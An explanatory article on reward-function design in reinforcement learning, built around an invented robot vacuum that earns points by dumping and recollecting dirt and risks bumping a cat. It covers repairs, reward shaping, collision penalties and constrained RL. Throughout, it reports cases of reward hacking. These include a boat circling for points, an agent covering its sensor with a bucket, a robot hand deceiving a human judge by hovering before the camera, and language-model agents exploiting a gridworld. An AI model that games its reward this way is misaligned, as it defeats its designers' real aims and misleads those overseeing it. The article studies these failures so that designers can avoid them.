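# Why reward functions are hard to write: the robot vacuum and the cat

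## What is a reward function, and what is the robot being asked to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. The reward function is the rule that turns behaviour into a score. A person often writes this rule by hand, and it is then the only definition of success used in training. Designers have known for decades that a rule that looks sensible can reward behaviour nobody wanted. A robot vacuum is a convenient example for studying why this happens, because everybody knows what a clean floor is and the arithmetic is simple.

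### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent. Here it is usually the cleaning robot. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the agent's interaction with its environment as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state, meaning the situation it is in, and takes an action. The environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number, and the loop repeats. For a vacuum robot, the state might include its position, nearby dirt and how full its bin is, while the actions might be to drive, suck up dirt or empty the bin. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can set one action for each state or give probabilities over several. Some randomness is useful during training, because an agent that always repeats itself may never find anything better.

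Nobody shows the agent the correct action. This is the main difference from supervised learning, the method used to train programs that label photographs, in which each training example comes with the right answer. Bista compares reinforcement learning to a child learning to ride a bicycle. Nobody tells the child the correct angle for the handlebars, and the child falls off, adjusts and tries again. The designer of a reward function therefore rates results and leaves the method open. Much of the appeal is that the designer can train a robot to clean a floor well without knowing how to do it. The same freedom also causes problems, because the agent may find a method the designer never considered.

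What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in the run, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0$ only the first reward matters, and at $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally. Since both the policy and the world can involve chance, training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over the runs that a policy would produce. For example, *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion* (2026), a paper on training a robot to cross uneven terrain, defines the best policy as the one that maximises the expected return.

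Training raises the total reward over a run without checking whether any single step was sensible. Bista gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage and is low on battery. If it stays above a dense cluster of users, it earns a high reward now but may soon fail its mission. If it flies off to recharge, it earns less now but more over the whole run, so a well-trained agent recharges. The designer wants this behavior, but the best policy can also include steps the designer would hate. An action that earns nothing, or even loses a little, is part of the best policy whenever it leads to enough reward later.

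### The robot and its sixty minutes

The robot in this example and its figures are invented. A run lasts 60 steps of one minute each. The floor starts with 10 units of dirt, 4 of them around a sleeping cat. For simplicity, driving between patches takes no extra time. The robot can collect 1 unit per step, which earns +1, or spend a step emptying its bin onto the floor, which earns nothing. The reward function consists only of the +1 for collecting a unit, so it has no term for the cat, the contents of the bin or the state of the floor at the end.

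Suppose the robot collects every unit once and then stops. That takes ten minutes and, with $\gamma = 1$, gives a return of 10. Cleaning for the last ten minutes of the hour instead would also give 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, cleaning in the first ten minutes returns about 9.56 and cleaning in the last ten about 5.78, so the robot does better to clean early. Either way, a robot that collects each unit only once has nothing more to earn in the other fifty minutes. A robot that empties its bin onto the floor can use that time to earn reward again for dirt it has already collected.

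The designer who wrote "+1 per unit" presumably wanted a clean floor and an undisturbed cat rather than a large count of units, and probably other things she didn't think to mention. The true reward is the score that would rank behaviours exactly as she wants them ranked. The proxy reward is the reward function she actually wrote down to stand in for it, and the agent has access only to this proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the designer's job as picking a proxy such that an agent optimising it will score well on the true reward, in the world where she expects the agent to work.

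Three possible runs of the invented robot show how the two can come apart.

| Run (invented) | Proxy return, $\gamma = 1$ | Designer's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Collects all 10 units and leaves the cat asleep | 10 | best |
| Collects the 6 units away from the cat and stops | 6 | second |
| Collects all 10 units and hits the cat on the way | 10 | worst |

The proxy gives the gentle run and the rough run the same score, so nothing in training would favour the gentle one. Worse, it ranks the rough run above the cautious run that left four units on the floor. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) bases its formal definition on reversals like this. Under this definition, a pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other, so a tie does not count. Reward hacking, also called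 specification gaming, occurs when an agent gains proxy reward in a way that does badly by the true reward.

An incomplete reward function is not always dangerous. Skalse and colleagues describe another cleaning robot, which chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is truly worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy leaves out a third of the job but never reverses the true order of any two choices of rooms. If the designer rewards only the attic, some choices are reversed. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. As a rough guide, a designer can safely leave things out of this simple kind of reward function as long as they are together worth no more than the least valuable thing included. The invented reward function for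 the robot vacuum fails that test badly, because it rewards each unit of dirt and omits injury to the sleeping cat, which matters far more.

### Where the example comes from

The vacuum cleaner example comes from a textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). The chapter considers an agent that vacuums a dirty floor, and offers the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift as a plausible measure of its success. A footnote warns that "you often get what you ask for". Some clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. The footnote also explains that a designer might choose this measure anyway because the cleanliness of the floor, which is the real goal, is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt in the bag. Proxies often arise this way, even when the designer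 is careful.

Russell and Norvig used the term "performance measure" for a standard that outside observers apply to the agent. Their vacuum agent did not have to learn from it. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its behaviour based on its score, so a badly chosen measure becomes a practical engineering problem.

The now familiar version of the story appears in a later edition of the chapter, again called *Intelligent Agents*. The agent no longer needs dirt from outside, because it cleans the floor, dumps everything it has collected, and cleans it up again. The chapter recommends rewarding the clean floor itself, for instance with one point per clean square at each time step, perhaps with deductions for electricity and noise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the 2010 edition of the textbook for a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust to collect more, and treat it as a standard case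 of reward hacking.

Teaching material still uses the example, and small differences between versions can matter. In course code for University of Washington's *The Vacuum World*, an agent earns 100 points per piece of dirt, loses 1 point per step, and loses 1,000 if it does not return home. The program counts the pieces of dirt inside the agent at the time of scoring, so dumping dirt and picking it up again would gain nothing. A rule that adds a point at each pickup, like the one for the invented robot, gives points for the same piece every time, yet the English descriptions of the two rules could be almost identical. Slides from a University of Washington (2024) course start with one point per square cleaned, note that the agent can dump dirt and clean repeatedly, and ask students whether to add a large penalty for dumping.

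The best-known cleaning robot in AI safety research is a fictional one from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) that tidies an office with ordinary cleaning tools. The paper uses it to distinguish two ways of writing a wrong objective. The first leads to side effects, which are changes to the world that the reward function does not mention, as when the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. The second leads to reward hacking. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes might switch off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes might make some to clean up. The invented household robot has both problems. Its reward function does not mention the cat, and it can use its bin to make messes.

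In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2015 interview in Quanta Magazine, the textbook's co-author Stuart Russell imagined a household robot that finds hungry children and an empty fridge, and puts the cat in the oven for dinner. He was describing a robot that makes trade-offs while missing something obvious to humans. His story has no vacuum cleaner and no reward for collecting dirt. The version that combines these with the cat has no established first publication, and is best regarded as a teaching example that grew out of the older ones.

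### How real robot vacuums work

Unlike the robot in this example, commercial robot vacuums run largely on sensors, maps and rules written by engineers. *Establishing Reliable Robot Behavior using Capability Analysis Tables* (2020) sets out the behaviour of iRobot's Roomba, launched in 2002, as tables that link conditions to actions. For example, the dirt detector can trigger extra vacuuming of one spot, and at a cliff, such as the top of a staircase, both wheels spin backward. Later machines added laser and camera mapping, and their makers now advertise recognition software. ECOVACS claims that its robot identifies pet beds, food bowls and litter boxes and adapts its cleaning to work around pets. Dyson claims that its robot detects over 100 kinds of spills and stains and can repeat passes over stubborn ones. *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* describes how independent testers check some of this from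 outside, using a room with furniture in fixed positions and a companion test with cables, slippers and pet waste. The recognition software may well be the product of machine learning, but none of these sources describes a robot that collects points in somebody's living room and changes its habits to collect more.

Researchers have used rewards to train cleaning agents, mostly in simulation. *RL-Based Coverage Path Planning for Deformable Objects on 3D Surfaces* (2026) trained an agent to wipe curved surfaces in a simulator, then had a real robot wipe foam off the back of a human model. Each training run stopped once the agent had covered a target share of the surface, typically between 90% and 99%, because otherwise it could waste a lot of time on edges and corners. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), on robots that explore and map indoor spaces, rewards the robot for getting closer to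 the next goal and subtracts a penalty for every bump, much like a penalty for hitting the cat. The example most similar to the invented robot is in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), where a simulated cleaner on a grid of 25 squares can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward counts squares that do not look dirty to a cheap sensor, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. The agent trained on the proxy finished with 23 of a possible 24 proxy points and no deliveries.

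## Why does paying for dirt collected reward spilling it?

The hypothetical robot gets +1 for each unit of dirt it collects, so it earns 10 by cleaning the floor once and returning to the dock. It then has fifty minutes left and ten units of dirt in its bin.

If the robot empties the bin onto the floor in minute 11, it earns nothing in that minute but 10 points over the next ten. Collecting ten units and dumping them takes eleven minutes, so the robot can do this five times in 55 minutes for 50 points, then collect 5 more units in the last five minutes. This gives it 55 points, the highest possible return under this rule, and leaves 5 units on the floor, half as much dirt as at the start. A robot that dumps only four times runs out of dirt after earning 50 points, and one that dumps six times has only 54 minutes left for collecting.

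A discount factor looks as if it might help, since the reward for recollected dirt comes late. It shrinks the advantage but never removes it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cleaning once returns about 9.56 and dumping all hour returns about 41.6. With $\gamma = 0.5$, dumping is ahead by only about a thousandth of a point, but it is still ahead. The two policies are identical for the first ten minutes. After that, one of them earns a series of rewards, each multiplied by some positive power of $\gamma$, and the other earns zero. Discounting matters when an agent has to give up reward now to get reward later, and a docked robot has nothing to give up. (Whether a robot in training would discover dumping is a separate question from whether the rule favours it.)

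### Paying for work instead of a clean floor

The rule rewards the act of picking up dirt, but the designer wants the floor to be clean. In most homes, collecting more dirt means a cleaner floor, because nobody spills dirt on purpose and each unit collected leaves one fewer on the floor. But if the robot can spill dirt as well as remove it, it can get more reward by spilling dirt and collecting it again, without making the floor any cleaner.

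Amodei and colleagues give a cruder example. A designer notices that an office-cleaning robot's success is usually proportional to how fast it uses supplies such as bleach, and so rewards the robot for using them quickly. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. They cite this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being good when people use it as a target. Dirt collected is a much better measure than bleach consumed, but it fails for the same reason.

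The standard advice is to reward the result. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) condenses this advice from two textbooks into one rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." A designer who knows something about good methods can put that knowledge into the agent's starting policy instead of the reward.

Designers have a reason to ignore this advice besides the ease of weighing dirt in a bag. A robot that learns only at the end of the hour how clean the floor is gets one number for sixty decisions and has to work out which of them mattered. Knox and colleagues describe the same difficulty in driving, where much of the value of a trip depends on whether the car arrives. Designers are therefore tempted to reward sensible-looking behavior along the way, and 13 of the 19 driving papers Knox and colleagues reviewed did so.

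### Three ways to repair the rule

The designer could penalize the robot for dumping dirt, reward it for reducing the amount of dirt on the floor, or penalize it each minute for whatever dirt is there. The table applies each rule to four runs, assuming that $\gamma = 1$ and that tipping over a plant pot takes one minute and puts 20 units of soil on the floor.

| Run (all figures invented) | +1 per unit collected | Same, minus 1 per unit leaving the bin | Fall in floor dirt | Minus 1 per unit on the floor, each minute |
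|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans in the first ten minutes, then docks | 10 | 10 | 10 | −45 |
| Waits, then cleans in the last ten minutes | 10 | 10 | 10 | −545 |
| Dumps and collects all hour | 55 | 5 | 5 | −310 |
| Cleans, tips over the plant pot, collects the soil | 30 | 30 | 10 | −255 |

The obvious patch is to subtract reward for each unit of dirt dumped, which closes this particular loophole if the penalty is at least 1 per unit. At a penalty of 1, a robot that collects 55 units and dumps 50 scores 5, half of the 10 it would earn by cleaning without dumping. At 0.9, a robot that dumps four times still scores 14. The designer also needs an exception for emptying the bin at the dock, or the robot will be penalized for doing its job properly.

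The plant pot is a bigger problem. Its soil was never in the bin, so the penalty doesn't apply, and the robot earns 20 for collecting it. That brings its total to 30, three times what it earns for only cleaning the floor. The designer had seen dirt come out of the bin, so the rule they wrote covers only dirt from the bin.

Paying for the fall in total floor dirt avoids having to list the places dirt can come from. Write $D_t$ for the amount of dirt on the floor after $t$ minutes. The reward for each minute is the amount by which $D$ falls, and the return over $T$ minutes is

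$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel, leaving the starting dirt minus the final dirt. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. It closes both loopholes, because tipping over the pot subtracts 20 from the reward and collecting the soil adds 20 back, and the same holds for the contents of the bin. It also holds for a bag of flour that the designer never thought about.

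The same cancellation removes any reward for cleaning early. Only the amounts of dirt at the start and end of the hour count, so a robot that leaves the dirt for fifty minutes earns the same 10 as one that cleans immediately. A discount factor below 1 would restore a mild preference for speed. It would also make spilling a slight loss, because the penalty for the spill comes before the reward for cleaning it up and so is discounted less.

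Penalizing the robot each minute for the dirt still on the floor directly rewards early cleaning. A robot that starts at once leaves 9 units after the first minute, 8 after the second and so on, for a total of −45. Waiting fifty minutes lowers the total by another 500. This rule is close to the textbook's recommendation of points for clean squares. It ranks the robot that dumps all hour above the one that cleans late, because the dumping robot's floor is less dirty on average, and a designer who comes home at the end of the hour might well disagree. But training aims for the highest-scoring run, and under this rule that run is the right one.

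### Covering the camera

All of this assumes the reward function has access to the true amount of dirt on the floor, but in practice something has to measure it. Suppose a camera does, and the robot spends its first minute covering the lens, after which the camera records no dirt. Under the per-minute penalty, the robot then scores 0 for the hour, compared with −45 for actually cleaning the floor as fast as possible. Rewarding the fall in dirt doesn't help, because recorded dirt drops from 10 to 0 in one minute. The robot immediately gets a reward of 10, which is as much as it would get for cleaning the floor, and slightly more if later rewards are discounted.

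Rewarding the robot for the condition of the floor is better in principle than rewarding it for dirt collected, but a measurement of the floor's condition is easier to fake. The counter that measures collected dirt is in the bin's intake and registers dirt only when dirt goes through it.

Amodei and colleagues describe an office robot that could close its eyes to avoid seeing messes. They point out that capping the reward wouldn't stop this, because the cap has to allow the reward for a clean floor, and a blinded robot reports a clean floor. They also note that, in theory, some reward function based on the agent's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. For the vacuum, that function would have to take into account that the lens went dark just before the dirt disappeared. Such functions often depend on long stretches of history in complicated ways, which makes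 them too hard to use in practice.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested a very similar case in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their agent moves around a small grid and waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out, and the reward is the number of plants that look watered. One square holds a bucket, and when the agent puts it over its head, every plant looks watered. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. They consider whether the test is unfair, since an agent has no way of knowing that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like switching on a sprinkler. That seems right, and it is a good reason to blame the reward function, which would give the same reward for a sprinkler that watered every plant as it gives for the bucket.

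A human judge can be fooled in a similar way. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was trained from human feedback to grasp an object. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, so the person watching thought it was holding the object.

### Rewards for making progress

The cancelling sum in the second repair is a simple case of a general result about reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster. An early failure shows why this result was needed. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of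 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In each full circle, riding away undid all the progress towards the goal, but the agent kept the reward for that progress.

Klassen (2016), in slides presenting *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a bicycle moving along a row of places toward a goal worth 100 points, where it loses 1 point for every step. If each step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back earn a net 1 point. With no discounting and no time limit, a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough will earn more than any reward for reaching the goal.

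The paper Klassen was presenting supplied the remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be any function of the state. When the agent takes action $a$ and moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a term of this form never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment or the reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that other forms of shaping can still be safe in particular settings, though no other form is safe in all of them.

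The proof rests on the same cancellation as before, this time with discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. In a run that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The extra rewards then add the same constant to the return of every policy, so they cannot change how the policies rank. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each place along the row. A step forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now loses it, so each round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus. Individual steps in a loop can still earn reward, as Bahrpeyma notes, but the agent cannot raise its total by looping.

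*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that when a run stops after a fixed time, the term for the final state remains, and it depends on where the policy has taken the agent. The usual fix is to set the potential to zero at the end of every run.

When the conditions hold, shaping can save a lot of training. On a grid where each step costs 1 and moves go as intended 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. They report that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps explain why this is harmless. A learner that receives these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but uses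 the potentials as its initial estimates of how good each state is. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

### What shaping cannot repair

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the designer's original reward function, even if that function is a bad one. Suppose the designer keeps the original +1 per unit collected and adds a shaping term whose potential is minus the amount of dirt on the floor, set to zero at the end of the run. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards add up to 10 for every policy. Cleaning once now returns 20 and dumping all hour returns 65, so the gap is still 45.

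The second repair, which rewards the fall in floor dirt, has no base reward and consists only of differences in this same potential. It gives the robot a reason to clean only because the final dirt $D_T$ stays in the sum. If the designer follows the usual advice and sets the final potential to zero, every policy receives a total reward of 10, and a robot that never leaves its dock receives all of it in the last minute. The designer therefore still has to specify the robot's task.

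OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of an agent going in circles for points, which occurred in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a player's score reflected the aim of finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

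Krakovna and colleagues class the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This fairly describes the targets' role in the game, but the agent had no separate reward for finishing. To use the theorem's guarantee, a designer would have had to write one first and then turn the points for targets into differences in potential.

Both cases are old, the bicycle almost thirty years, but the behaviour is easy to reproduce. Leike and colleagues built a small version of the boat race in which the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Their trained agents stepped back and forth on a tile instead of completing laps. If the agents had lost 3 points for each step back, this would have earned them nothing.

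Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the same grid into text and trained language models on it. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled into the same back-and-forth and earned about 22 points, while their hidden score for progress around the track ended near zero. The reward function only partly explains this result, because Çağatan and Zhao estimate that completing laps would have earned up to about 50 points even on the visible reward. The models found the nearby points immediately and never tried a full lap.

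## How large should the penalty for hitting the cat be?

Every rule so far has been about dirt, so a robot that follows the best of them may still drive into the cat. The obvious fix is a penalty of $P$ points each time the robot bumps the cat. The designer has little basis for choosing $P$, since dirt and bruised cats have no common unit. Whatever value she picks acts as an exchange rate between them. At $P = 45$, one bump cancels out 45 units of dirt, so training will favor bumping the cat whenever that lets the robot collect more than 45 extra units.

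The robot's figures in this section are again invented, with $\gamma = 1$. They assume the repaired rule, which rewards a decrease in floor dirt, so that dumping doesn't complicate the calculations.

### A price that goes out of date

Suppose cleaning the 4 units around the cat carries a 10% chance of a bump. With a penalty of $P$, the robot gains $4 - 0.1P$ points on average by going in, so it stays away only if $P$ exceeds 40. More generally, the break-even penalty is the reward at stake divided by the chance of a bump.

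Setting $P$ at a million to protect the cat could stop the robot from learning to drive well. Suppose that early in training the robot has a 2% chance of hitting the cat for each unit it collects, anywhere in the room. Each unit is then worth $1 - 0.02P$ on average, which is negative once $P$ exceeds 50. Above that, the robot does best by staying in its dock and scoring 0. It then gets no practice at driving near cats, so it may never become skilful enough to score above 0 by cleaning.

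| Penalty $P$ (all figures invented) | Cleaning 4 units beside the cat, 10% risk | Cleaning 20 units beside the cat, 10% risk | Clumsy robot cleaning all 10 units, 2% risk per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +2 | +18 | +6 |
| 45 | −0.5 | +15.5 | +1 |
| 100 | −6 | +10 | −10 |
| 250 | −21 | −5 | −40 |

Any value between 40 and 50 satisfies both conditions, so the designer settles on 45. Then the cat starts to shed, and fur builds up to 20 units beside it. If the risk comes from driving up to the cat, it is still 10% however much fur is there, and the break-even penalty rises to 200. At 45 the robot now gains 15.5 points by going in. The cat is no tougher than before and the designer's feelings about it are the same, but the penalty has stopped working. No single value can now do both jobs, since the beginner needs one below 50 and the skilled robot needs one above 200. (If each extra unit of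 fur brought its own share of risk, the break-even penalty would stay at 40. The designer therefore needs to know how the risk arises as well as how big it is.)

Skill has a similar effect. A robot that improves until it has only a 1% chance of a bump will go in for 4 units of dirt unless $P$ exceeds 400. If it cleans once a day at a penalty of 45, it will hit the cat three or four times a year in exchange for about 1,460 extra units of dirt. The designer might think that a fair trade, in which case the robot is right to go in. If she thinks it a terrible one, then 45 never reflected how bad she thinks a bump is. She chose it because it produced the behaviour she wanted in one room at one stage of training.

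### What published driving rewards charge for a crash

Knox and colleagues worked out a way to read this kind of price off a finished reward function. It needs three runs, $\tau_A$, $\tau_B$ and $\tau_C$, in order from worst to best. The middle one is a safe default that the agent can always choose. The other two are the bad and good outcomes of a gamble. At some probability $p$ of the good outcome, the gamble and the default are worth the same:

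$$G(\tau_B) = p\,G(\tau_C) + (1-p)\,G(\tau_A)$$

Here $G$ is the return of a run, and $p$ is the indifference point. For the vacuum, the default is to clean only the 6 units away from the cat. The gamble is to clean all 10, which returns 10 if it goes well and $10 - P$ if the robot bumps the cat. Solving the equation gives $1 - p = 4/P$. At $P = 45$, gambling has the higher expected return whenever the risk of a bump is below about 8.9%, and the designer can decide whether she would accept that risk.

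Knox and colleagues applied the method to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked, a car that completes its trip and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten reward functions they studied most closely. Under seven of those nine, a car that was certain to crash halfway would still earn a higher return by setting off than by staying parked.

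The other two at least ranked the parked car above the crash. To see how much risk the reward functions allowed, Knox and colleagues converted the indifference point into a distance driven per collision, $\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)$ times the length of a trip. The fraction is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip the car covers before crashing. They compared the results with American accident figures. None of the 9 reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16–17-year-old. Even the strictest favored driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a teenager.

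One of the nine comes from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards of safety don't apply. The drunk teenager is also a rough benchmark, obtained by multiplying the crash rate of 16–17-year-olds by 37. But a gap of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training and which would usually make a crash late in a drive count for less.

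The designers of these reward functions had a reason to be lenient, the same one that kept the vacuum's penalty below 50. A heavy penalty can teach an agent that drives badly not to drive at all, because staying still earns it a higher reward. Some evidence suggests that harsh treatment of collisions slows learning. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) examines the common practice of ending a navigation robot's training run at the first collision and scoring it as a complete failure, which keeps the robot from practising on difficult arrangements of obstacles. Allowing a few collisions before each reset let the robot reach a target success rate with less experience, and small allowances gave the most consistent gains.

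Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real but reject a lenient penalty as the solution. A designer can instead start training from a policy that already drives tolerably, or use careful reward shaping. Knox and colleagues also point out that a penalty low enough for a beginner becomes too weak as its driving improves. They suggest setting the true penalty at a level that would be right on a real road, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it step by step to the true value. For the vacuum, $P$ might start at 20 and climb to 250 or more as the robot learns to steer. The low early penalty is only a training aid, and the final reward function reflects how bad the designer believes a collision is.

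She still has to choose a final value for $P$. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring outcomes in money by asking what people would pay to avoid each one. Governments already do this for human lives. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per life to price small reductions in the risk of death. If the cat's owner would pay 10 cents to have a unit of dirt removed and $500 to prevent a bump, $P$ is 5,000, and collecting 4 units of dirt justifies at most a 0.08% risk of a bump. I suspect most owners' answers would depend a good deal on how the question was worded.

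### When no number works

With the shedding cat, the penalty had to be both below 50 and above 200. A researcher can spend a long time tuning a reward function without noticing that the requirements conflict like this. Liu, Kang and Ha (2025) used algebra to find such a conflict in *Learning a High-quality Robotic Wiping Policy Using Systematic Reward Analysis*, though theirs was between doing a job well and finishing it, not over the size of a collision penalty.

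A simulated robot arm had to wipe a tabletop through a series of waypoints while pressing down with a force of 60 newtons. The naive reward function gave a small reward for each step of good wiping and a bonus for finishing. If the bonus is too small, the arm maximizes its reward by wiping forever, and if it is too large, by hurrying between waypoints and wiping badly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus must be well above 99 times the best single-step reward to make finishing better than endless wiping. To prevent hurrying, it must also be well below roughly 99 to 101 times that reward, so practically no bonus meets both conditions.

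Liu and colleagues therefore changed the form of the reward. They drew rings around each waypoint and rewarded good wiping once per ring instead of at every step. Once the arm has crossed all the rings, further wiping brings only small penalties for abrupt movement, so a modest bonus is enough to make finishing worthwhile. The success rate rose from 58% to 92%, and the arm no longer wiped endlessly.

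The improvement also raised the average error in force from 267 to 333 on their measure. A further version, in which a language model adjusted the weights during training, reduced the error to 243 and raised success to 98%. All of these results came from simulation. The weights still mattered in the new form. When Liu and colleagues deliberately started with a finishing reward one tenth the size of the reward for quality, the version with rings alone still hardly ever succeeded after 600,000 training steps.

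### Setting a limit instead of a price

For the cat, the usual change of form is to drop the price and set a limit. The robot should collect as much dirt as it can, provided that the expected number of bumps per run is no more than some figure $d$. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards.) Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, a paper on training robots to follow instructions safely, write the problem like this:

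$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over the runs it produces, and $c$ is a cost that the designer keeps separate from the reward $r$. For the vacuum, $c$ could be 1 at each bump and 0 otherwise. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first earns a return of 90 at a cost of 12, and the second earns 70 at a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first policy, even though it exceeds the limit. A penalty above about 2.9 per unit of cost would make it pick the second, but the designer would have to know that figure in advance.

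The usual way to train under such a limit finds the penalty automatically. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out, an ordinary learning algorithm trains on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The number $\lambda$ (lambda) is a Lagrange multiplier, and it does the job that $P$ did before. After each round of training the program compares the measured average cost $\hat{J}_C$ with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

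$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ (eta) is a step size. Too many bumps push $\lambda$ up, and fewer bumps than the limit let it drift down.

Suppose the vacuum's limit is 0.01 bumps per run, the step size is 100, and the robot adapts fully between rounds. At first $\lambda$ is 0 and the robot cleans around the cat in every run. It averages 0.1 bumps per run, which is 0.09 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 9 per round. After five rounds $\lambda$ is 45 and the robot keeps away from the cat. With no bumps, $\lambda$ falls by 1 per round until it drops below 40. The robot then cleans around the cat for one round, and $\lambda$ rises by 9 again. $\lambda$ ends up hovering around 40, the break-even penalty from before, without anyone having to calculate it. If training continues when the fur reaches 20 units, $\lambda$ climbs until it hovers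 around 200, with the limit still at 0.01.

In the long run this robot visits the cat's corner in one round out of ten, and averages exactly 0.01 bumps. A fixed penalty does not reliably produce that result. Below 40 the robot always goes in, above 40 it never does, and at exactly 40 every mixture of the two scores the same. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives a worse case. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With any fixed penalty on $\sin x$, the answer lands at one end of the range, where it either breaks the limit or leaves $\cos x$ larger than necessary. The correct answer is between the two ends, so no fixed penalty gives it.

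Ramirez and colleagues also make a point about honesty that seems to me at least as important as the mathematics. If the requirement is "no more than one bump in a hundred runs", people can check whether the robot meets it, and they can see when someone loosens it. If an engineer instead lowers $P$ from 45 to 35, the change looks like routine tuning.

### Do limits work better on robots?

Gong, Yao and colleagues (*Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, 2026) compared limits with penalties on a robot that has to follow one person through a crowd. The robot must stay close to that person without running into anybody, much as the vacuum must clean near the cat without hitting it. They trained two versions in a simulated walled space with 40 people. One had a single reward that included penalties for distance and danger, and the other had a separate limit on each.

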